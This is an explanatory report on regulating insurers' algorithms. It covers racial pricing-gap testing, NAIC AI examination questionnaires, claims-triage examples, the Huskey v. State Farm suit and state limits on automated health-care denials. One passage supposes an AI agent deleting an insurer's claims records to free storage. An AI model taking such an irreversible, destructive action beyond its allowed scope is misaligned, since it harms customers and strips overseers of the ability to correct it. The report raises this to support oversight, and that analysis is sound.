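A conventional significance test assumes there is no racial gap and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. An insurer with few customers will usually pass because it has too little data to show a gap, while one with millions of customers will fail over a gap of a few cents. Colorado's 5% threshold keeps large insurers from failing over such small gaps, but a small insurer can still pass for lack of data.

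Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption by treating the insurer's gap as too large until the data show that it is within a tolerance set in advance. Drug regulators have long used it to decide whether a generic medicine acts enough like the original, because failing to find a difference would be weak evidence that the two are similar.

The analyst computes a 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of gaps that fit the data. The model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If only part of the interval lies within the tolerance, the result is "insufficient information" and the insurer has to collect more data. The invented cases below use a tolerance of 5% in either direction.

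| Measured premium gap | 90% confidence interval | Colorado's draft | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% to 3% | No further testing | Pass |
| 8% | 6% to 10% | Test each variable | Fail |
| 8% | −1% to 17% | No further testing | Insufficient information |

The third insurer has the same measured gap as the second, but too few customers for the gap to be statistically significant. Colorado's draft would require no further action from it, whereas an equivalence test would be inconclusive.

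Huang and Hooker argue that the burden of proof belongs with the firm because the firm controls the pricing system. That is reasonable for a large auto insurer, but a small life insurer might never sell enough policies in Colorado to leave the third category, even if its model is fair. A regulator could let such companies pool several years of data or use their applications from other states, although the Academy cautioned that applicants in Colorado may differ from those elsewhere in the country.

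### Thirty-four auto insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied these tests to quotes that the news organization ProPublica collected for a 2017 investigation. The data contain one annual liability quote from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote is for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry.

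The average quote was $482 in the 104 zip codes where at least half of the residents are not White, 35% higher than the $356 average elsewhere. Claims do not explain all of the difference, since the average cost of claims per insured car was only 12% higher in those zip codes, according to state data. After controlling for that cost and for whether the zip code is in Chicago, Huang and Hooker still found a gap at every company, from $34 a year at Garrison, a USAA company, to $158 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty.

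All 34 companies failed the equivalence test, which required a gap of no more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. The 5% limit comes from Colorado's draft and the ratio from employment law. Based on the published confidence intervals, 17 of the 34 would have passed if the ratio had been the only requirement.

These results compare zip codes, and the data do not include drivers' race. A White teacher and a Black teacher at the same address would get the same quote. The gap between racial groups is also smaller than the gap between zip codes, because each group lives in both kinds of zip code. If half of a state's Black drivers and a tenth of its White drivers lived in majority-minority zip codes, a $100 gap between the two kinds of zip code would mean a $40 gap between the groups.

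In 2017, the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, argued that the measure of risk, the state's average claims, is a poor substitute for each company's own loss experience. The claims data, which cover 2012 to 2014, are also older than the quotes. Differences in loss experience could easily explain a gap at one company, whose customers in those zip codes may be costlier than average. They are a less convincing explanation for a gap in the same direction at all 34 companies, although a change in claims since 2014 could affect every company at once. Illinois regulators could settle much of this with insurers' own data by zip code.

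The paper's main contribution is statistical. Standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, usually assume that the outcome varies randomly, as when two people with identical characteristics have different claims. A pricing formula has no such variation, because the same customer always gets the same quote. The regression's unexplained variation comes only from the difference between the insurer's real formula and the analyst's simpler one, and that difference can be systematically larger in some zip codes than in others.

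For a regression with one explanatory variable x, where r is the unexplained part of each price and n the number of prices, the two formulas for the variance of the slope are:

- conventional: (Σr² / n) / Σ(x − x̄)²
- corrected: Σ[(x − x̄)² r²] / [Σ(x − x̄)²]²

The conventional formula averages the unexplained parts over all zip codes. The corrected formula, called a sandwich estimator, gives more weight to the unexplained parts in zip codes where x is far from its average. Huang and Hooker used a version that also adjusts for unusual observations. The corrected standard error was 78% larger than the conventional one at one company and 32% smaller at another, so a simple safety margin could not replace the correction. Using it did not change any conclusion about conditional demographic parity, because the gaps were large enough to detect with either standard error.

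The correction transformed the proxy test. Huang and Hooker asked whether the claims-cost variable was standing in for a zip code's racial makeup, by checking how far its coefficient moved when they added the minority indicator. The usual calculation treats the two regressions as independent and adds up their uncertainty. But both use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when the analyst subtracts one coefficient from the other. The corrected standard errors were 92% smaller on average. With the usual formula, none of the 34 shifts was statistically significant, and with the corrected one all of them were. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 companies whose coefficient also moved by more than 10%. (The paper twice gives the number as 17, but its list has 16 names.)

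The 16 flags add less evidence than they seem to. The shift equals the minority gap times a number that depends only on the zip codes, which are the same for all 34 companies. The published figures for Metropolitan Property and Casualty, Farmers Automobile and Geico Indemnity each imply a shift of about 9% of the minority gap. The proxy test therefore mostly divides the same gap by how strongly the company's prices respond to claims costs. As a result, it flags USAA Casualty, which has a gap of $35, but not Metropolitan Group, which has a gap of $120.

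The count of 34 also overstates the breadth of the evidence, because several companies belong to the same group and the two State Farm companies have identical estimates. Still, the study makes a good case against the usual formula, since a regulator who used that formula to test for proxies would rarely find any.

### Privacy

To run Colorado's test, a life insurer would have to estimate the race of every applicant, including people who chose not to disclose it. Some estimates would be wrong, and the insurer could misuse the data. The draft rule does not limit how long the insurer may keep the estimates or who inside the company may see them. A regulator could require the insurer to store them apart from its pricing systems and delete them after the test.

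Asking customers their race would give better data than estimating it, but some states restrict the question, and many customers would wonder why an insurer wants to know. In its letter, New York says it does not expect insurers to collect more data on protected traits solely for testing. A British government body has suggested a third option, in which a trusted outside organization holds the demographic data, links it to a company's decisions and reports only the results. Xin and colleagues consider this approach often more reliable than estimation, and they advise treating tests on estimated race as a diagnostic tool, not as proof of discrimination. An insurance department, or a contractor working for several states, could do this without the insurer seeing anyone's race.

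### Which factors to control for

The result of any conditional demographic parity test depends on which factors are permitted as controls, and statistical methods cannot determine which ones should be. If the analyst controls for too few factors, differences in risk are counted against the insurer, while controlling for too many hides disparities that come from the variables under suspicion. In the credit-score example, the groups' average prices differ by $56, but the gap is zero if the analyst controls for the score. Use of the score then passes the test, even though race affects price through it.

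In the North Carolina data, adding a zip code's income, poverty and unemployment to the controls cut the gap by about a third, from $2.55 to $1.74. Both figures use reported race. Whether the smaller figure is more accurate depends on whether an insurer may charge people more for living in a poor area, which a legislature could reasonably decide either way.

A fixed list of controls at least prevents an insurer from trying different ones until the gap disappears. Huang and Hooker want the insurer to commit to its controls, tolerances and formulas before seeing the data. That would also answer the main worry about the ACLI's flexible version, since insurers could choose controls suited to their products but could not change them after a bad result.

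### Conflicting definitions of fairness

Even with perfect data on race, no set of prices can meet every definition of fairness when costs differ between racial groups. The table applies three measures of fairness to the credit-score example.

| Pricing plan | Gap between the groups' average prices | Gap between the groups at the same score | Gap between a group A and a group B driver who each cost $600 |
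|---|---|---|---|
| Score only ($530 and $670) | $56 | $0 | $140 |
| Score corrected for race ($550 and $650) | $40 | $0 | $100 |
| Score and traffic | $140 | $100 | $0 |
| One price for everyone ($600) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A single price of $600 does well on all three measures, but it overcharges drivers who cost $500 to insure and undercharges those who cost $700. Among the plans that vary prices by customer, the one that charges equal prices for equal costs has the widest gap between the groups.

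Boonen and colleagues found the same conflict in real insurance data, with gender as the protected trait. One correction method did best on fairness between groups, and another on treating similar individuals alike. They then searched for compromises that score reasonably well on several measures. Such a compromise may suit an insurer that wants to reduce disparities voluntarily, but it is less helpful to a regulator, who has to tell the insurer in advance which measure counts and how large a gap will lead to a penalty.

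## Examinations of insurers that use AI

Testing for racial disparities requires data that only the insurer holds. Apart from rate filings, a state insurance department gets such data mainly by examining the company.

### How a market conduct examination works

In a market conduct examination, a state inspects how an insurer treats its customers. Most states do not run these examinations on a fixed schedule. Analysts look for companies that stand out, using complaints, other states' findings and the Market Conduct Annual Statement, a yearly set of figures such as how many claims an insurer closed without payment. If one auto insurer pays nothing on 35% of its collision claims and its competitors pay nothing on 20%, the department will want to know why, and it usually starts with a letter or a request for data. If the answers don't settle the matter, it can order a targeted examination of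 claims alone, or a broad one that also covers sales, underwriting and pricing.

State examination statutes give examiners access to an insurer's books, records and computer systems. The commissioner can subpoena documents, question employees under oath, and suspend the license of an insurer that refuses to cooperate. The insurer generally pays for the examination.

Examiners rarely have time to read every file, so they often check a random sample, perhaps a hundred claims, against state law. Under the benchmark in the NAIC's handbook for market examiners, errors in more than 7% of claim files, or more than 10% of other files, suggest a general business practice, which trade practices statutes can treat as an offense.

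The examiners then write a draft report, and the insurer typically has 30 days to dispute it. The commissioner can adopt the report, reject it or send the examiners back for more evidence. An order may require the insurer to change its procedures, reopen old claims and pay customers the shortfall. Under the NAIC's model trade practices act, the fine is at most $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total, or $25,000 and $250,000 for flagrant violations, though states set their own amounts. Repaying customers can therefore cost a large insurer far more than the fine. Many cases end in a settlement.

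### Financial examinations and multistate work

A financial examination assesses an insurer's solvency. The insurer's home state conducts one at least every five years, and other states ordinarily rely on its report. Some models matter in both financial and market conduct examinations. For example, if a model's predictions of the final cost of injury claims are 15% too low, an insurer that uses them to set reserves will look financially healthier than it is. If adjusters also use the predictions to cap settlement offers, injured people will get too little.

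State regulators discuss national insurers in closed NAIC meetings, and a few lead states can run one market conduct examination whose settlement the others join. This avoids dozens of examinations of the same company. Regulators took this approach with life insurers in the early 2010s and found that some had used a federal list of deaths to stop annuity payments, but not to find people who were owed money from life policies. MetLife agreed in 2012 to pay the states $40 million. The case involved simple data matching and no AI, but the same approach would suit a vendor's model that many insurers use.

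### The four exhibits

The NAIC wrote the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until 2026, for use in both kinds of examination. The September 2026 draft, version 5.0, consists of four questionnaires. A department can send all of them, start with the first, or limit them to the subject of its examination.

Exhibit A is a table with rows for 12 business areas, such as marketing, underwriting, claims and reinsurance, and another for anything else. In each row, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses and how many of them are recent. It then counts the models that directly affect consumers and, separately, those with a material financial impact, each split into generalized linear models, generative or agentic AI, and other machine learning. The insurer also submits an inventory of its models with the risk level it has assigned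 to each.

A model counts as directly affecting consumers if it makes decisions about them or recommends decisions to an employee. The definition excludes models that only provide information, a third category called "support." An AI-written summary of a claim could fall into that category, although an adjuster may well deny the claim if the summary omits a key fact.

**Exhibit B** covers the AIS Program that the NAIC's model bulletin expects. A department can choose a checklist or a longer narrative form. In the checklist, the insurer gives the document and page number where its program deals with each of 16 topics, including complaints about AI, staff training and oversight of vendors. In the narrative form, the insurer describes its practices, including whether someone independent of the developers tested each system, how it finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced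 the AI. The NAIC notes that these questions create no new requirements.

**Exhibit C** has 15 questions about each high-risk model. They cover who built the model, whether the insurer can modify it, its known limits, the date of its last test and how the insurer checks that it complies with the law. The last question is about any action against the insurer over the model, from an informal agreement to a fine. Insurers set their own criteria for high risk, so examiners may want the inventory as well.

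Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, with space for a regulator to add more. The insurer explains how a model uses each type and whether the data came from inside the company or from a vendor. The types include weather, vehicle details, race, social media, voice analysis and a customer's requests for reasonable accommodations. The completed exhibit would show an examiner that a model uses local crime statistics, but not how much weight the model gives them.

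### Examining a claims-triage model

Suppose an auto insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and runs them through a vendor's triage model. The system pays low-scoring claims automatically, assigns mid-scoring ones to adjusters and refers high-scoring ones to the fraud unit. Customers in a few city ZIP codes, where 20,000 of the claims originate, complain of long waits. The state insurance department opens a targeted examination of claims and sends the insurer all four exhibits.

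| Exhibit | The insurer's answer | What the examiner would pursue |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model only assigns work, so it has no direct impact on consumers | The system pays some claims without a person, so it belongs in the count |
| B | The company has a written program, and the vendor validates the model | Whether anyone at the insurer tested it, or connected the complaints to it |
| C | Moderate risk; last tested before launch, two years ago | Whether the model has drifted, and whether the insurer can change it |
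| D | Vehicle data, past claims, ZIP codes and crime statistics | Whether location drives referrals to the fraud unit |

These answers give the examiner a theory, but testing it requires claim files. Say the fraud unit received 1,600 claims from the city ZIP codes and 1,600 from everywhere else. It confirmed fraud in 80 of the first group and 320 of the second. Confirmed fraud is therefore 0.4% of claims in both areas, but the model referred 8% of the city claims and only 2% of the others. (Nobody investigated the claims that the model did not refer, so the true fraud rates could still differ.)

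Suppose also that the insurer missed the state's payment deadline, without good reason, for all 2,800 customers whom the fraud unit cleared. Their claims make up 2.8% of all claims, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three of them. That is well under the 7% benchmark, and the insurer would pass. About 88 of every 100 claims would be late in a sample drawn only from the fraud unit's files.

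The benchmark is meant to allow for occasional employee mistakes. But a model repeats its mistake in every similar case, so a low overall error rate can conceal a consistent failure for one group of customers. In this example, the Supplement is useful mainly because the examiner can use it to decide which files to sample.

The late-payment charge would be easier to prove, since claims statutes and regulations set deadlines. To prove unfair discrimination, the department would also have to show that the city claims were no riskier than the rest. An order could require the insurer to pay interest on the late claims and to retest the model without the location data.

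### The pilot

Twelve states began testing the questionnaire in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. They were to meet monthly but met nearly every week, according to the NAIC minutes of August 2026. Some added the exhibits to a market conduct or financial examination already scheduled, and others sent the exhibits as a separate questionnaire. In July, some had sent nothing because they were waiting for an examination to begin (NAIC, 2026). Every state could change or add questions, which helped each department but will make the answers harder to compare.

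Insurers could comment in writing and through a survey that ran until September 30. The NAIC's staff summary, *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, describes how version 5.0 changed in response to the comments and the states' experience. Staff clarified when insurers should count whole systems or individual models. They also settled on the term "AIS Program," after confusion over whether "governance framework" meant something else. Version 5.0 explicitly requests information that earlier drafts had only implied, most importantly a model inventory. It also adds questions about how insurers explain their models' decisions and oversee vendors' models.

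Companies in the pilot often received several exhibits at once because states wanted to test the exhibits. Staff expect narrower requests in ordinary use, and version 5.0 includes an example in which an examiner stops after Exhibit A.

### GLMs and materiality

Generalized linear models (GLMs) were one of the harder subjects, and the working group held a panel on them with actuarial organizations in July. Version 5.0 warns that GLMs, like other machine learning, can discriminate unfairly. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* (September 2026) described the revision as broadening the pilot. NAIC staff, however, expect the separate columns to help departments limit their follow-up questions.

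Leaving generalized linear models (GLMs) out of AI examinations would have little effect on oversight of auto or home pricing, where rate review already covers them. It would matter more in underwriting and claims, where an examiner could miss, for example, a simple formula that decides who gets an offer of coverage.

The revised treatment of materiality is more worrying for consumers. The Supplement takes its definition from the NAIC's handbook for financial examiners, which sets materiality at the dollar amount above which an error would change the examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. The regulator can set the threshold or accept the company's own, with an explanation. This definition makes sense for judging solvency, but it can exclude errors that are serious for consumers. If a claims model underpaid 2,000 drivers by $400 each, the $800,000 total would be trivial to an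 insurer with a billion dollars in capital.

Version 5.0 partly avoids this problem by counting consumer impact separately from financial impact. However, Exhibit A has a single line for the materiality threshold and does not limit it to the financial columns. Materiality also helps determine which models are high-risk for Exhibit C. The definition of "inherent risk," the risk before controls, mentions only economic loss and inaccurate financial reporting. The same revision dropped an earlier definition of the degree of potential harm to consumers. A department examining claims should probably set its own threshold, based on the number of customers affected as well as dollars.

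### The fall 2026 vote

The working group planned a 30-day comment period on version 5.0, a 14-day period on version 6.0, and a vote on version 7.0 at the NAIC's fall meeting. The NAIC agenda listed the group's session for November 16. It is unclear whether the group adopted the Supplement there and, if so, with what changes.

The September draft would not require any state to use it, even if adopted. Its exhibits are optional, and the NAIC's existing handbooks take precedence where the two differ. Those handbooks still determine which companies a department examines.

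### The trade groups' objections

On December 5, 2025, eight trade groups representing life, health, annuity, property and casualty insurers and reinsurers wrote to the regulators preparing the pilot. In the letter, which the NAIC published, they asked to comment on a third version before any state started. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that the groups also objected to mandatory participation, the lack of a set duration, and possible penalties for what regulators found.

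Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, described the NAIC's AI evaluation tool as optional, according to *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (Hilton, 2025). Regulators could choose whether to use it, but an insurer that received it under a state's examination authority had to answer. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised companies to treat a request like the early stage of an examination.

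The regulators made some concessions on process. After collecting line edits until December 2, they set aside four hours on December 7 to review the draft line by line. They then planned an updated draft and public sessions for February, before the pilot began, and reported on the pilot's progress at seven meetings in spring 2026, according to the NAIC (2026).

Regulators made no concessions on penalties. The NAIC (2026) plan for the pilot left states free to take other regulatory action on AI at the same time. Insurers reasonably argue that the threat of a fine discourages the candid answers a pilot depends on, but a department can hardly promise to ignore customers who were cheated. It could give insurers time to correct problems they report, as Colorado's 2021 law does for discriminatory models.

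The objection about duplication has had more effect. An insurer that sells in twelve pilot states could have received twelve versions of the same questionnaire, so the states held calls to coordinate their requests. Version 5.0 lets an insurer point to answers it has given to any state, and the department may accept them if they are still current. A guaranteed right to reuse answers would save insurers more work, but it would also tie one state to another state's questions.

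Some objections to scope concerned the data questions in Exhibit D. One commenter on version 2.0 suggested leaving them to the NAIC's privacy working group. The NAIC kept the exhibit, but departments may now tailor it to the line of insurance.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of health insurers, wanted narrower questions so that its members would not breach confidentiality agreements with AI vendors, according to Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States*. Version 5.0 still requests vendors' names in Exhibits C and D. Regulators are to cite their legal authority and all applicable confidentiality statutes when they send a request. Insurers can usually defend disclosures that the law requires, so citing the authority helps them with their vendor contracts. Protection still varies because each state applies its own confidentiality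 law.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) was more favorable, telling regulators that a consistent tool would benefit insurers as well as departments and calling the four exhibits "a structured yet flexible foundation."

### AM Best on insurers' controls

Examiners can easily collect an insurer's AI policy, but it is harder to find out whether anyone follows it. In the August 2026 presentation to regulators, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best argued that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance.

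Imsirovic suggested looking for evidence in four places:

- an inventory that shows which decisions each system affects and how much it can do alone;
- records of what the company did when monitoring found a problem;
- an example of a person who challenged a system's result, changed it or stopped the process;
- proof that the company can detect a vendor's update, test its effect and return to an earlier version.

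By this standard, a monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence. For AI agents, Imsirovic would also look for tested permissions, a log of every action, and a way to shut the system down and restore a safe state.

When asked about AI governance, insurers usually say that a human is in the loop. Ommen asked whether companies had begun to put such procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that most of the information came in conversation and that documents were still scarce. AM Best has no formal process for collecting data on AI governance, so this account rests on what companies chose to tell it, and they have an interest in sounding careful. Imsirovic worried most about companies new to AI, which may introduce it without thinking through the risks. Companies that started earlier tend to have higher ratings and better-established risk management.

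Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada distinguished AI errors that can be reversed from those that can't. An employee can correct false information that a chatbot gives a customer, but an insurer may never recover if an AI agent deletes its claims records to free up storage. The narrative version of Exhibit B includes a question about whether AI actions are reversible and the checklist version does not, so the narrative is the better choice for a department worried about agents.

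Exhibit C has a related weakness. Its questions concern a model and its version number, but Imsirovic pointed out that an insurer can change the risk without changing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a larger computing budget alone improved models' performance on simulated cyberattacks by 59%. An insurer might make a comparable change by giving a model permission to issue payments. An examiner who records only the version number would miss that change.

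### Fines, orders and what stays private

It is hard to tell from public records how often insurance departments penalized companies over algorithms in 2025 and 2026. Holland & Knight's lawyers saw no significant enforcement in 2025, but much of what examiners do never becomes public.

In one public case from outside the insurance departments, the Texas attorney general sued Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity in January 2025. The suit alleged that the companies secretly collected drivers' location data through software in other companies' phone apps, and that insurers used the data to justify higher premiums. It relied on the state's insurance code as well as its privacy law. It mainly concerned how the companies obtained the data rather than whether a pricing model treated customers fairly.

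Confidentiality hides cases at several stages. States commonly publish final examination reports, but their laws generally keep the working papers confidential, where an examiner would record how a model behaved. Market regulators discuss particular companies in closed sessions. Many problems also end without a formal order. The last question in Exhibit C lists informal agreements, voluntary compliance plans and outside monitoring among the possible actions against an insurer, and the insurer has to disclose them only "to the extent permitted by law."

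Even a published order may not mention an algorithm. If the department in the triage example fined the insurer, the order could simply cite 2,800 late payments under the claims statute, and a reader could not tell that a model had caused them.

Some secrecy in examinations is reasonable because it protects trade secrets and people's medical and financial records. Departments could still publish totals, such as how many examinations covered an algorithm and how many led an insurer to change one. The NAIC already publishes the results of its surveys of insurers' AI as totals, without naming the companies.

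## Algorithms in claims and medical approvals

An examiner who finds a problem in an insurer's claims software must tie it to a legal duty. For car and home insurance, most of those duties come from unfair claims settlement statutes, which states largely based on an NAIC model act. More than a dozen states now also have laws on algorithms in health insurance. Federal law keeps those state laws from covering most workers with employer health plans and nearly everyone in Medicare's private plans.

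### Duties in car and home claims

Under a typical statute, an insurer must acknowledge a claim promptly, investigate it reasonably before refusing to pay, and explain any denial. Once its liability is reasonably clear, the insurer must try in good faith to settle promptly and fairly. Many states also set deadlines in days.

A triage model mainly affects how quickly an insurer handles claims. If the claims it holds back for an adjuster or fraud investigator miss the state's deadline without good reason, the insurer has broken the rule, even if the model sorted every claim sensibly.

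Estimating software affects how much an insurer pays on a claim. A program that assesses photographs can price a dented bumper but can't detect the bent frame behind it. Suppose the program estimates $1,800 and the repair shop then finds another $900 of damage. The insurer has a good defense if it promptly pays the extra $900, but it probably hasn't investigated reasonably if it holds the customer to the first estimate.

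A fraud score is a reason to investigate a claim, but it is weak grounds for refusing to pay. In the earlier example of an auto insurer's triage model, the fraud unit confirmed fraud in 400 of the 3,200 claims that the model referred. If the insurer had denied claims on the score alone, it would have denied seven claims that the unit cleared for every fraudulent one.

State insurance departments do most of the enforcement. In Illinois, the director of insurance can penalize an insurer for improper claims practices listed in a state statute if the insurer commits them knowingly or often enough to show a persistent tendency. Customers cannot sue under that statute, but they can sue on the policy, and a court can award them more if the insurer's conduct was vexatious and unreasonable.

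State Farm will pay $45 million after Oklahoma's insurance department found that it had failed to pay roof claims properly (Monies, 2026, *State Farm to Pay $45M After Oklahoma Insurance Investigation*). A department can bring a case like this without establishing whether an adjuster or a program caused the underpayments.

### The value of a totaled car

When a car is not worth repairing, the insurer usually pays its "actual cash value," what it was worth just before the accident. Insurers often buy this calculation from a vendor, whose software finds similar cars for sale nearby and adjusts their prices for mileage, options and condition. State Farm used data from Audatex, and its valuations included a "typical negotiation adjustment," a reduction made because buyers often pay less than the asking price. If comparable cars averaged $12,000 and the adjustment was 4%, the customer would receive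 $11,520.

Car owners in Tennessee sued over the reduction. A trial court let about 90,000 of them proceed as a class, and a panel of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Loses Appeal in Totaled Car Value Class Action*, 2025). In April 2026 the full court reversed that decision 10 to 7, holding that State Farm had a right to show that it paid individual owners fair market value (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action*, 2026). Five other federal appeals courts had already blocked similar classes (Bongat, *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action over total-loss car valuations*, 2026).

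The ruling did not decide whether the adjustment is fair, but it made the question unprofitable for most private lawyers to litigate, since few people will sue alone over $480. A state insurance department is in a better position because it can examine the formula once and order the insurer to recalculate every payment.

### *Huskey v. State Farm*

Delay is harder to sue over than a low payment, and a racial pattern of delay is harder still, because customers see only their own claims. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Matteson, Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022, alleging such a pattern. NYU Law, whose Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law helped bring the case, described it as the first of its kind to use data specific to one insurer.

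Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. State Farm took almost four months to decide the claim and paid only for damage inside the house. A second plaintiff, Riian Wynn, joined in March 2023. A storm had torn the roof membrane off Wynn's townhome in Evanston and the neighbors' townhomes. Wynn, who is Black, and a White neighbor both had State Farm policies and filed claims on the same day. State Farm took more than eight months on Wynn's claim, about three months longer than on the neighbor's, and paid for less of the damage.

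The suit also relies on a 2021 survey of about 800 Black and White homeowners in the Midwest with State Farm policies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois lists the main results in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023).

| Experience with a claim | White customers | Black customers | Chance of a gap this large if race made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
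| Asked for more documents | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The gap in requests for documents is the strongest evidence. The gap in interactions is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The complaint did not describe any controls for the type of damage or the size of the claim, either of which could explain part of a delay. The survey also measures what happened to customers but not why, so prejudiced adjusters could have produced the same figures without any software.

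The plaintiffs blame the programs that State Farm allegedly uses to predict fraud and decide which claims need more scrutiny. According to *State Farm Discriminates Against Black Homeowners When Processing Insurance Claims*, the original complaint pointed to FRISS, a fraud-detection vendor whose tool allegedly considers neighborhood features such as "degree of urbanization."

They also allege that a biased fraud model reinforces itself. Suppose Black and White customers each file 1,000 claims, and 20 in each group are fraudulent. If investigators check a random 300 claims from Black customers and 100 from White customers, they will find about six frauds among the Black customers and two among the White customers. A model trained on those confirmed cases would treat Black customers as three times as risky and send investigators more of their claims.

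The plaintiffs sued under the federal Fair Housing Act, which allows private suits over disparate impact. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of their three theories:

- The law bars discrimination that makes a home "unavailable," but neither plaintiff had shown that State Farm's delay forced them to move out.
- It also bars discrimination in loans and other financial assistance for housing. A 1992 appeals court decision had held that insurance is not financial assistance.

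Judge Kendall allowed the claim that State Farm discriminated in a service connected with the sale of a home to proceed. Mortgage lenders require home insurance, and the service continues after the owner moves in. Kendall also rejected, for now, a defense based on the McCarran-Ferguson Act. At this stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling is not a finding that State Farm's software is biased.

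In February 2024 a magistrate judge limited the first phase of discovery in *Huskey* to tools that separate possibly fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones. The judge noted that the plaintiffs did not know whether such tools existed and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure." In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel it to hand over more information. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*.

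A state examiner could have started by sending State Farm the NAIC questionnaire, on which insurers report how many AI systems they use in claims. Drivers would need an examiner even more, because the Fair Housing Act does not cover car insurance.

### How utilization review works

In health insurance, a claims decision can determine whether a patient gets treatment. Utilization review is the insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary. It can take place before treatment (prior authorization), during a hospital or nursing-home stay, or after treatment, when the bill arrives.

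Suppose a doctor requests an MRI for a patient with back pain. The doctor's office sends the insurer a diagnosis code and notes. Software compares them with the insurer's clinical criteria, which might require six weeks of physical therapy before a scan. If the request meets the criteria, the software can approve it in seconds. If not, a nurse typically reviews it and passes doubtful cases to a physician, who may call the patient's doctor. If the insurer denies the request, the patient can appeal to the insurer and then, under most plans, to an independent reviewer.

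Automated approvals worry few people, since the patient gets the care and the insurer pays for any mistake. State legislators have therefore focused on denials.

### State limits on automated denials

The most influential law is California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer or its contractor uses in utilization review. The tool must base its output on the patient's medical history, the circumstances the doctor describes and other clinical records. It may not rely solely on group data, and it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

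Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. If care is denied, the insurer must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible. Decisions are due within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

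Read literally, the ban on delay could prohibit a tool that approves simple requests at once and sends the rest to a physician, because the second group waits longer. The legislature probably meant delays beyond the normal deadlines, since it plainly expected insurers to keep using these tools.

Two California agencies enforce the law. The Department of Managed Health Care oversees health maintenance organizations and many other plans, and the insurance department oversees the remaining health insurers. Both can inspect the tools and impose penalties. The insurance department's May 2025 guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management*, adds that a 2024 federal rule requires insurers receiving federal money to look for discrimination in these tools and reduce the risk of it.

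Other states followed. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four that passed bills in 2025, including Arizona and Maryland. Seven more passed laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an industry summary. The table compares California's law with some of the newer ones.

| Law | In force | Who must decide a denial | Limits on the tool | What regulators or the public can see |
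|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A physician or competent health professional | Uses the patient's own records; may not deny, delay or modify care | Regulators can inspect the tool |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | A licensed physician or health professional | Uses the patient's own data; may not be the sole means of denying care | Yearly reports on AI-aided denials |
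| Iowa HF 2635 | July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | May do the first review; may not be the sole basis for a denial | Denial letters name the criteria used |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 2026 | Not AI alone | May not use group data alone | Insurers disclose AI use and certify safeguards yearly |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | January 2027 | A clinician, physician or other competent regulated professional | Uses the patient's own records; may not use group data alone | Audit logs and written disclosures to state agencies |
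| Utah SB 319 | January 2027 | A reviewer using independent medical judgment | May not be the sole basis for a denial | Public approval and denial statistics |

Georgia's law, also due to take effect in January 2027, requires a licensed provider to approve each denial. Early drafts of Arizona's bill dealt with AI, but the final law simply requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, according to the American Medical Association. That wording avoids disputes over whether a program counts as AI.

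Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a person to review any decision to downcode a claim. Downcoding means paying a claim at the rate for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Indiana's rule on downcoding took effect in July 2026.

The word "solely" weakens most of these laws because an insurer can comply by having a physician sign each denial the software recommends, however quickly. If software sends a physician 1,500 requests a week, reviewing each for three minutes would take 75 hours, while reviewing each for six seconds would take two and a half hours.

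California's text addresses this problem better because it lists what the professional must consider. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) repeats much of California's language about the tool but requires only that a competent professional review and approve the denial and that someone review the plan's terms. Its audit logs partly make up for this. If they record how long each file was open, the Colorado Division of Insurance could spot six-second reviews without a patient complaint.

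Reporting can also reveal problems that would not be visible in any single file. Since June 2026, Maryland has required insurers to report adverse decisions every quarter, and its commissioner can investigate a significant increase. A jump in denials soon after an insurer introduces new software would be worth asking about even if a physician had signed every denial.

### How often insurers deny care

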